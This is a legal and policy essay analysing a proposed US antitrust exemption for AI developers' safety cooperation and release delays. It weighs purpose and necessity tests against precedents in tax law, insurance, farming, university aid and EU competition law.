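In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the leading tax case on exclusive purposes, an organisation that taught the public to avoid fraud wanted a tax exemption for bodies with exclusively educational purposes. The Supreme Court found that it also aimed to promote a profitable business community, and held that a single substantial non-educational purpose destroys the exemption, however important the educational purposes are. An AI developer that wanted both to stop cyberattacks and to protect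 its subscription income could lose on the same reasoning.

But tax law also distinguishes a purpose from a by-product. In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service accepted that an organisation that kept a public lake clean was charitable, although the owners of lakeside homes benefited. The organisation couldn't have cleaned the lake without benefiting them. Developers similarly can't delay a new model without some customers continuing to pay for the old one, so a court might treat that income as a by-product too.

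Between June and July, the sponsors changed what the test measures. Under the U.S. House of Representatives amendment, the test was whether more than an insubstantial part of "the use of the information or assistance" was for other purposes. A court could have examined that fairly directly. If Google sent OpenAI a list of suspicious accounts, for example, access logs would show whether OpenAI's security staff or its sales staff had opened it. The July bill applies the test to "the relevant action" instead. The sponsors probably had to change the wording because the bill now protects agreements to delay, and companies that agree to wait might not use any information at all.

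The change also helps a company that sends a warning. Under the June wording, Google's protection might have depended on what OpenAI later did with the list. Under the July wording, it depends on Google's own action, and a separate clause removes the exemption from a recipient that misuses what it receives. But the July wording also makes the sender's motives relevant, so a plaintiff could argue that Google sent the list partly to make OpenAI lose some paying customers.

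### A delay that also makes money

It is unclear how a court would apply the exclusive-purpose test to an agreement that serves both safety and profit. For example, two developers might agree to hold back their new models for 60 days while they fix a dangerous flaw. Engineers at both companies wanted the delay, but both finance departments had also calculated that it would bring in an extra $50 million from existing products.

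It might divide the action into parts. If the flaw took 45 days to fix and the companies added 15 days to sell more of their old products, a quarter of the delay would serve another purpose, which is hard to call insubstantial. The bill's reference to a "part of the relevant action" supports this approach. It works well when the companies have extended the delay for commercial reasons, but it doesn't help when all 60 days serve both purposes.

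A court could instead ask what the companies would have done without the money. The income looks like a by-product if they would have agreed to the same delay at a loss of $50 million, and like a purpose if they agreed only after their finance departments promised a profit. This is probably the fairest approach, but it requires a judge or jury to decide what a board would have done in a situation it never faced. Directors may also have had different motives, with one voting for safety and another for the $50 million.

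Under a strict purpose test, companies would control what they write down. Part of a board's job is to consider how a 60-day delay would affect revenue, but its lawyers might advise it to keep the subject out of the minutes. The test could therefore favour companies with disciplined lawyers over companies that keep candid records.

Just Security says the burden of proof, the exclusive-purpose condition and the bill's other safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That is reasonable for a company that uses safety as a pretext, because it would have to persuade a court with its own documents. It is less convincing for sincere companies that agree to far more than they need, because the bill has no necessity test.

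### War, pandemics and washing machines

Congress has used necessity conditions before. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency drafted an agreement on distributing medical supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

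Section 708 requires findings that the agreement is necessary for its defence purpose and that the companies could not reasonably achieve that purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or with none. The word "reasonably" allows officials to reject an alternative that would work in theory but take too long. Companies that rely on the legal defence must prove that they acted within the agreement. They lose the defence if the other side shows that they acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws".

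Section 708 therefore treats purpose almost in the opposite way to the Collaboration Act. A company doesn't have to prove that its motives were good, but it loses its protection if a plaintiff proves that they were bad. Another federal law, on emergency supplies of natural gas, combines the two approaches. A company must prove that it acted "solely" to comply with a presidential order or request, and it loses its protection if its opponent proves that it meant to injure competition.

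Section 405 of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 allowed companies to cooperate on vaccines and other defences against disease and biological weapons. It exempted conduct only to the extent that the conduct would not have "any substantial anticompetitive effect that is not reasonably necessary" to make the product available. The section's text, listed in the U.S. Code as *Collaboration and coordination*, sets an expiry date of 31 March 2025.

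That wording requires a separate test for each harmful effect. If two vaccine makers agreed to share a factory and to stop separate research on a rival vaccine, the government could exempt the factory sharing but not the agreement to stop research. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who submitted each agreement to the antitrust authorities, also had to explain why those particular participants needed to cooperate. The companies could exchange information about costs only if the project reasonably required it, and they could never agree on the product's price. If AI companies agreed to a delay, similar wording would let a court protect the first 30 days and leave the next 150 to ordinary antitrust law.

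The European Union has the broadest version of the test. Article 101 of its main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. According to Conventus Law, an agreement must produce benefits, be indispensable to them, give consumers a fair share of them, and not eliminate competition. To be indispensable, both the agreement and each restriction in it must be reasonably necessary for the benefits.

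In 1999, the European Commission applied these conditions to an agreement to withhold products. Manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing-machine sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. Customers lost some cheap machines, and the manufacturers lost a way to compete. The Commission still allowed the agreement. It considered alternatives such as information campaigns and an industry-wide efficiency target, and concluded they would not work as well. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines.

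The washing-machine decision is encouraging for AI developers because European officials accepted a benefit to the general public, not just to the people buying the product. But the officials could compare machines by their electricity use and purchase price, and there is no similar way to measure the risk that a model will help someone make a virus.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines offer a "soft safe harbour" to common sustainability standards, under which a standard that meets six conditions is unlikely to raise competition concerns. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* lists the conditions, which include an open and transparent process, voluntary adoption, freedom for each company to adopt a stricter standard, and no exchange of sensitive commercial information. Congress could apply most of them to AI safety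 standards without requiring an inquiry into the companies' motives.

The safe harbour excludes agreements that limit the participants' output, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines*. Such agreements must meet the general rules, including indispensability if they restrict competition. The guidelines also condemn agreements to do no more than the law requires, such as the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit. Bellis (2023), in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU*, thinks the guidelines rely too much on the four conditions. Companies have a practical reason to agree, since they must judge for themselves whether they meet all four and may learn years later that they were wrong.

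### The universities that had to ignore wealth

A long lawsuit over university financial aid shows what can happen when one participant breaks a condition of an exemption. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and MIT, which had been meeting to agree on how much aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The universities said that bidding for the best students would use up money that poorer students needed. Congress responded with a temporary exemption, which it rewrote in 1994 as section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act and renewed several times.

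Section 568 let universities agree on common principles for measuring a student's financial need, as long as they admitted all their students "need-blind", without regard to family finances. This condition doesn't depend on the universities' reasons for cooperating. It also looks much easier to judge than whether an agreement has an exclusive purpose, because a university either considers wealth in admissions or doesn't.

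In January 2022 former students sued 16 universities, and later added Johns Hopkins. They said the universities had used a shared formula to reduce aid, and that at least nine had favoured wealthy applicants, such as the children of donors. Inside Higher Ed reports that the Justice Department said in a brief that it thought the exemption could not cover an agreement between need-blind universities and universities that were not.

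Judge Matthew Kennelly refused to dismiss the case in August 2022. Several universities argued that they were need-blind themselves and should keep their protection whatever the others did. But Kennelly read the exemption as protecting none of them if any university in the group was not need-blind. The universities objected that such a narrow exemption would discourage cooperation. He replied that Congress had made similar choices in other exemptions and that his job was "to effectuate the text", according to Daily Maverick.

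The need-blind condition was also hard to apply. Some universities argued that it didn't cover students they had admitted from a waiting list. Higher Ed Dive reports that Kennelly rejected this argument because the statute covers all students. In January 2026 he refused to decide the case without a trial. LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities’ Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026) explains that the parties still disputed whether the exemption applied, given evidence that some participants were not need-blind.

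Twelve of the 17 universities have settled for a total of almost $320 million, according to *Henry, et al. v. Brown University, et al* (2026), a statement by Berger Montague, one of the students' law firms. Brown paid $19.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Lawsuit over Brown’s lack of athletic scholarships dismissed in federal court* (2024), although the university said it had left the group about a decade before the suit. Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania are still contesting the suit. The students' economist put the damages at $685 million, or about $2.1 billion after trebling. Courts normally subtract settlements after trebling, so the remaining five could owe more than $1.7 billion.

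Kennelly let the case proceed on behalf of 74,000 students in June 2026, according to Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al*. An appeals court agreed in August to review that decision, and Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds* reports that this has delayed the trial. No jury has yet decided whether the universities violated the condition or the law.

AI developers could face the same problem. The Collaboration Act says that a company claiming the exemption must prove that "the entity's actions" had an exclusive purpose, which suggests that a court would judge each company separately. But the delay track protects "agreements for the exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks. If Google joined a delay for safety and OpenAI joined mainly for revenue, a customer could argue that the agreement itself had two purposes and that neither company was exempt.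 Google would be in a worse position than Cornell because it can't inspect the motives of OpenAI's directors, whereas a university can ask another how it admits students and perhaps have someone check.

Congress should therefore state that a company keeps its protection despite another participant's bad purpose, unless it knew about that purpose or ignored obvious signs of it. Ignorance of the agreement's terms shouldn't preserve protection, because every participant can read them.

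### Can judges compare alternatives?

The main objection to a necessity test is that judges are bad at deciding what an industry needs. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court considered limits on education-related benefits for college athletes, such as postgraduate scholarships and paid internships. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that antitrust law doesn't require businesses to use anything like the least restrictive means. He warned judges to remember their limitations "as generalists, as lawyers, and as outsiders". He also cited the leading antitrust treatise, in which Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp write that a skilled lawyer can easily imagine a less restrictive version of most joint arrangements.

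Courts also get little practice at comparing alternatives. The law professor Michael Carrier reviewed 222 rule-of-reason decisions from 1999 to 2009 and found that 97% ended at the first step because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition, so judges seldom considered whether less restrictive means would have worked.

A judge's mistake could be much more serious in AI safety than in college sports. Some colleges spend too much if a judge wrongly decides that athletes may receive paid internships, but criminals may shut down hospitals if a judge wrongly decides that ten days is long enough to repair hospital software. Developers that feared such a ruling might agree to too short a delay, or to none.

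These are strong reasons to reject a least-restrictive-means test, but weaker reasons to reject a reasonable-necessity test. The Court in *Alston* still ruled against the NCAA, because the trial judge had found its rules "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". A judge doesn't need to know the ideal length of a delay to see that two years is too long for a repair that takes a month. A purpose test also raises difficult questions. Judges who know little about software repairs can hear from engineers on both sides, but no expert can testify to what a director was really thinking.

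A statute could reduce the risk of hindsight bias by requiring courts to judge necessity on what the companies knew when they made the agreement and each time they extended it. It could also require the companies to record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A court would then compare the delay with a few realistic options instead of every alternative a customer's lawyer might suggest years later.

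### Thirty days for trusted users

Three developers, Hazel, Rowan and Willow, have each finished a model that finds serious flaws in common software. They agree to limit access to trusted users, such as browser makers, banks and hospitals, for 30 days. Software makers estimate they need about 25 days to repair the worst flaws. If any developer released its model to everyone sooner, criminals could use it to find the same flaws, so no developer can prevent this by restricting only its own model.

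The delay costs other customers about $60 million, and an outside adviser expects it to prevent $400 million in damage from cyberattacks. Before the board voted, Hazel's finance chief told it that the delay would also bring in $20 million from Hazel's older model.

In a second version of the agreement, the parties never mention revenue and sincerely believe that more time is safer, but the restriction lasts 180 days. It prevents $410 million in damage, only $10 million more than the 30-day version, and costs customers $360 million.

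| Condition | 30 days, with the finance chief's advice | 180 days, with no commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Met | Met |
| Primary purpose | Met, if the board cared mostly about the flaws | Met |
| Exclusive purpose | Uncertain | Met |
| Reasonable necessity | Met | Not met |
| Proportionality | Met easily | Met narrowly |
| Least restrictive means | Probably not met, because 25 days might do | Not met |

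The exclusive-purpose test is more likely to protect the worse agreement. Hazel would have to persuade a court that the $20 million was a by-product, while the developers in the 180-day version could produce records showing no purpose other than safety. The extra 150 days cost customers $300 million and prevent $10 million in damage, but the Collaboration Act would probably protect the 180-day agreement.

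Proportionality doesn't solve this problem if a court looks only at the totals, because the value of the first month makes up for the next five. The long delay fails the least-restrictive-means test, but the short one probably does too, because of five days that a careful engineer might want in case a repair failed. Reasonable necessity is the only condition in the table that clearly distinguishes the two agreements.

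Congress could replace the delay track's exclusive-purpose requirement with requirements of primary purpose and reasonable necessity. Hazel would then keep its exemption despite the finance chief's advice, if safety was its main reason, and its board could discuss money openly. All three developers would have to justify the 30 days, which they could do with the software makers' estimates. They could extend the restriction if the repairs took longer than expected.

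The information track needs a lighter test. An engineer at Hazel who discovers that criminals are using a new jailbreak should be able to send it to Rowan without working out whether sharing less would have been enough. Requiring a good-faith safety purpose, limiting how Rowan uses the message, and banning the sharing of prices and launch plans would protect customers well enough. Necessity should matter only when the message contains competitively sensitive information, such as a release date that Rowan needs in order to repair its software in time.

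## How do exemptions grow beyond their purpose?

Scope creep is the gradual extension of an exemption to conduct, companies or purposes that Congress did not originally intend. Companies can interpret the exemption's wording too broadly, and Congress can add new parties or subjects. Competitors who meet lawfully can then make an unlawful agreement, and companies can defend a restraint on competition as incidental to the protected work. The bakers' exemption for dangerous flour could grow in all four ways.

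| Route | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Elastic words | The bakers say white flour is dangerous because it makes people fat, and agree to bake less white bread |
| Amendment | Congress adds cafés, and later adds stale flour |
| Lawful meetings | At a meeting about a poisoned batch, the bakers also settle the price of rolls |
| Incidental terms | The bakers withdraw the poisoned loaves and agree that nobody will refund more than $1 |

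### Insurance and the business of insurers

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from most federal antitrust law where the states regulate it. Insurers have argued that other things they do, such as buying drugs, are part of that business too.

In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), Blue Shield of Texas had offered pharmacies a contract under which they would charge policyholders $2 per prescription and Blue Shield would reimburse only what they had paid for the drug. Owners of 18 independent pharmacies in San Antonio sued. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the exemption didn't cover the contracts, because Congress had exempted the business of insurance rather than everything insurers do. Insurance spreads risk among policyholders, the Court reasoned, while these contracts only reduced what Blue Shield paid for drugs. The pharmacies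 later lost the case anyway, because the contracts were legal under ordinary antitrust law.

In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court turned this reasoning into a test. An insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable, and a chiropractor whose work was reviewed called this price-fixing. The Court asked whether the practice spread risk, whether it was an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involved only the insurance industry. It found that the committee's work met none of these criteria.

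An AI exemption should therefore cover an activity rather than an industry or a department. An exemption for "the work of AI safety teams" would soon cover whatever companies assigned to those teams. The U.S. Senate bill avoids this mistake by tying the exemption to listed risks. But its information track covers anything "relating to" those risks, which is a much looser test than "integral". In a 1995 case about employee benefits, the Supreme Court said that "relate to", read as broadly as possible, would have no practical limit.

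### Potatoes that nobody planted

The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers join together in "processing, preparing for market, handling, and marketing" their products. In the 2000s potato growers formed cooperatives to reduce their acreage. Buyers sued, alleging that the growers had paid farmers to plant less and used satellite images and aircraft to catch cheats.

In 2011 Judge Lynn Winmill, of the federal court in Idaho, concluded that the Act did not protect agreements to limit planting. Production appears in the Act's description of who may join a cooperative but not in its list of what members may do together. Winmill thought the omission made economic sense, because farmers who jointly market a crop can't overcharge for long if each is free to plant more when the price rises. The ruling came early in the case, and the growers settled before an appeals court could review it, so other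 judges may disagree.

A court could not confine the Collaboration Act in the same way, because the bill's delay track lists "development" and "training" as well as "release" and so covers the AI equivalent of planting. Congress could leave out those two words if it wanted to protect only delays in releasing finished models, and a court would probably respect the omission. To protect pauses in training, however, Congress would have to keep the words and limit the exemption in some other way.

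### Adding a merger to a television law

The Sports Broadcasting Act of 1961 let professional sports leagues sell their teams' television rights together. In 1966 the two main American football leagues wanted to merge, partly because they were bidding against each other for players. Congress amended the Act to allow the merger, on condition that it increased the number of clubs, and attached the amendment to a tax bill. An exemption written for broadcasting then also covered a merger that ended the two leagues' competition over players' pay.

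The wording of the original exemption was much harder to stretch. It covers "sponsored telecasting", and in *Shaw v. Dallas Cowboys* (1999) a federal appeals court held that this didn't include a package of games the league sold to satellite subscribers.

An amendment can also be a sensible response to experience. Congress extended the joint-research law to production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004, but it kept the law's exclusions and gave the additions only partial protection. Amendments are more worrying when they get little scrutiny. Congress used a pensions bill to exempt the matching of young doctors with hospitals, without holding hearings, and the sponsors of the AI exemption have tried to add it to the annual defence bill. According to Gold, that effort took on "new significance" as the argument over AI safety grew.

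The Collaboration Act would be easy to enlarge because one list of risks governs both tracks. Suppose Congress added fraud to the list in 2028 so that developers could warn each other about voice-cloning gangs. The same amendment would also let them agree to delay any model that might help a fraudster. A sponsor could present it as a minor change to information sharing, and few members would notice that it also covered agreements to delay models.

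The bill also takes its list of covered nations from a law on military purchases of sensitive materials. If Congress later added a fifth country to that law, developers might argue that the exemption had grown too. They would probably lose, because courts usually read a reference to a specific section to mean that section as it stood when Congress passed the referring law. The sponsors could avoid the argument by naming the four countries in the bill.

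### What competitors do after the meeting

In the 1990s the main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, fixed its price worldwide. They used a trade association with false agendas to explain why they kept meeting, and were caught largely because the FBI had recorded them. AI developers would have a much better excuse to meet regularly. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication about competition, raised this concern about a security alliance whose members planned to share sensitive information and best practices. It warned that they operated without government oversight and risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act.

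A few economists have studied research joint ventures, in which companies share the cost and results of research, to test whether lawful cooperation leads to collusion. In *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts identified ventures from the notices that participants file under the joint-research law, and examined changes in the participants' market shares.

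Suppose four companies with 60% of a market do research together. If the research lowers their costs and they cut prices, they should win customers from outsiders, and their share might rise to 65%. If they instead use the venture to agree on higher prices, customers should leave, and their share might fall to 55%. The fall suggests collusion because better research can't explain it.

Duso and colleagues found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to large networks, linked by several ventures at once. Ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make them more efficient. The researchers corrected statistically for possible differences between companies that join ventures and those that don't. They inferred collusion from market shares, so their results do not show how much customers overpaid or identify particular cartels.

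In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland used a change in the Justice Department's leniency policy to test whether companies join research ventures to collude. From 1993, the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began would automatically escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier without making joint research less useful. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the change should not have affected how many joined.

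Goeree and Helland combined records of ventures formed from 1986 to 2001 with data on individual companies. After the policy change, the probability of joining a venture fell by an average of 34% for telecommunications companies, 33% for computer and semiconductor makers, and 27% for oil refiners.

That doesn't mean a third of the ventures were cartels. Some honest companies may have stayed away because they feared a partner would accuse them. Other changes in the 1990s, such as telecommunications deregulation, could also have affected the results. Congress's 1993 extension of the joint-research law to production is a less likely explanation, because it should have encouraged companies to join. Goeree, who now publishes as Michelle Sovinsky, released a final version in 2022 that reached the same conclusion, but it isn't separate confirmation because it revises the earlier work.

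These studies are moderately strong evidence that joint research can help competitors collude, and the AI industry has some of the features that should cause the most concern. The leading developers compete directly, and several are also linked through the Frontier Model Forum, investments and cloud contracts. The Mercatus Center has urged the antitrust agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures are good for competition if they are reasonably limited to activities such as research, testing and validation. The findings of Duso and colleagues support that presumption much more strongly for a venture between an AI developer and a hospital than for one between OpenAI and Google.

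The evidence applies less well to brief warnings. A research venture may bring managers together for years, whereas an engineer can send a competitor a jailbreak in two minutes without further contact. The market-share method would also be hard to use on AI. Shares can change quickly whenever a developer releases a better model, and if all the leading developers took part, few outsiders would be left to gain customers.

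Goeree and Helland's results also suggest a reason to keep cartel members afraid that one of them will confess. The Collaboration Act would preserve that fear for price-fixing, since it doesn't change the leniency policy or stop a court from hearing what happened at a safety meeting. The fear would not deter an unnecessarily long delay that the exemption protected, because the participants would have no violation to confess.

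### The $30 credit

A company can also claim that a restraint is a minor part of something the law allows. In *Maryland and Virginia Milk Producers Association v. United States* (1960), a farm cooperative supplied about 86% of the milk that dealers bought in the Washington area. It bought Embassy Dairy, a large dealer that farmers outside the cooperative had sold to. The cooperative defended the purchase as part of marketing its members' milk, which the Capper-Volstead Act allowed. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the farmers' right to market together did not include a right to suppress competition from others.

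Suppose two AI developers agree to delay their new models for 60 days while they fix a dangerous flaw. Many customers bought annual plans because they expected those models, so the companies also agree to give each of them a $30 credit. The companies say the credit will keep angry customers from pressing for an early release. Without the agreement on credits, competition would have raised the amount to $50. Four million such customers would lose $80 million in total.

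The companies would argue that the credit passes the exclusive-purpose test because it is an insubstantial part of a genuine safety delay. A judge might call $80 million substantial, or might compare the credit with the whole delay and call it insubstantial. If Congress extended the ban on price-fixing to the delay track, the judge would not have to make that comparison.

### Can the companies be trusted?

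Critics of an exemption often begin by questioning the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse, but they also proposed their own structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington", so they object to the exemption more than to the talks. Law360 reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. The Collaboration Act's purpose test reasonably addresses the charge that the companies are lying, but not the worry that they will sincerely agree to more than safety requires.

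The Trump administration's complaint about "moat-digging", reported by Law360, concerns the exemption's effect on other companies. A delay that binds only the leading developers should reduce their lead, since it gives everyone else time to catch up. The complaint is much stronger if the leaders can also restrain outsiders, for example by cutting off a start-up that refuses to join. The delay track may permit this.

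Other officials have been more cautious. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the law by collaborating. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

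In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies don't need immunity to share safety information, and that collusion would help them escape the lawsuits that normally deter dangerous products. She compares the request for immunity to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post. She says that law left technology companies accustomed to special treatment.

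The bill exempts companies only from antitrust law, so someone injured by an AI model could still sue its developer for negligence. But courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care. If four developers agreed on a weak safeguard, each could defend itself in court by citing the other three's use of it. Teachout also wants many independent enforcers, so that companies can't escape by winning over one agency. The bill still allows private and state antitrust lawsuits, but they would fail against conduct that qualified for the exemption.

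Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies would manage to form a cartel like OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates output. Hoffman argues that technology executives are too competitive and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants no part of one. If Meta stayed out, customers could switch to its models, and the other companies would find it expensive to hold back. But competitive executives have formed cartels before, and they need to cooperate only while it is profitable. A holdout would also give the others a reason to organise a boycott.

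### The experts' case against an exemption

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published comments from seven antitrust experts. Six opposed a formal exemption or thought it unnecessary, and several preferred agency guidance. One saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and thought a standards organisation could suffice. Another feared that Congress would enact rules that technology would soon make obsolete. The seventh would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, because they thought leaving it to existing law risked a slippery slope.

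The survey is useful but small. It covered slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers apply more directly to the delay track than to warnings about jailbreaks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes several routes with different amounts of protection and oversight.

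The bill's text justifies the fear of obsolete rules. It includes no procedure for updating its list of risks and no expiry date for the exemption. If a listed danger became easy to control, developers could still claim it as their reason for delaying a model, although the claim would be harder to prove.

### Is everything else "entirely outside"?

Supporters of the bill, writing in Just Security, answer fears of scope creep by arguing that coordination beyond good-faith work on covered risks would fall "entirely outside the Act's protections" and remain subject to every existing remedy. They developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors' offices on the text, so they know the draft well but are not neutral.

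The reply is accurate for the clearest abuses, but it goes too far for several others.

| Conduct | Would ordinary antitrust law still apply? | Reason in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors fix a price after discussing jailbreaks | Yes | The information track doesn't permit price-fixing |
| Competitors delay a model without giving notice | Yes | Notice must come before the delay begins |
| Competitors exchange release dates to prepare safety tests | Perhaps not | The dates may relate to a covered risk, and the bill doesn't exclude them |
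| Competitors agree on a $30 credit during a delay | Uncertain | It may be an "insubstantial part" of the delay |
| Competitors sincerely delay a model for far too long | Probably not | The bill tests purpose but not necessity |

The exemption's conditions matter only if somebody brings a case, and customers may never learn of a delay because the notice is confidential. Even the Justice Department may use the notice only to seek an injunction, which apparently rules out using it to prosecute a crime. If a notice mentioned a side agreement on prices, prosecutors could still bring a criminal case with other evidence, such as emails or a confession, but the companies would argue that investigators had looked for that evidence only because of the notice. Congress could remove this obstacle by letting prosecutors use a notice as evidence of any agreement that the exemption doesn't protect.
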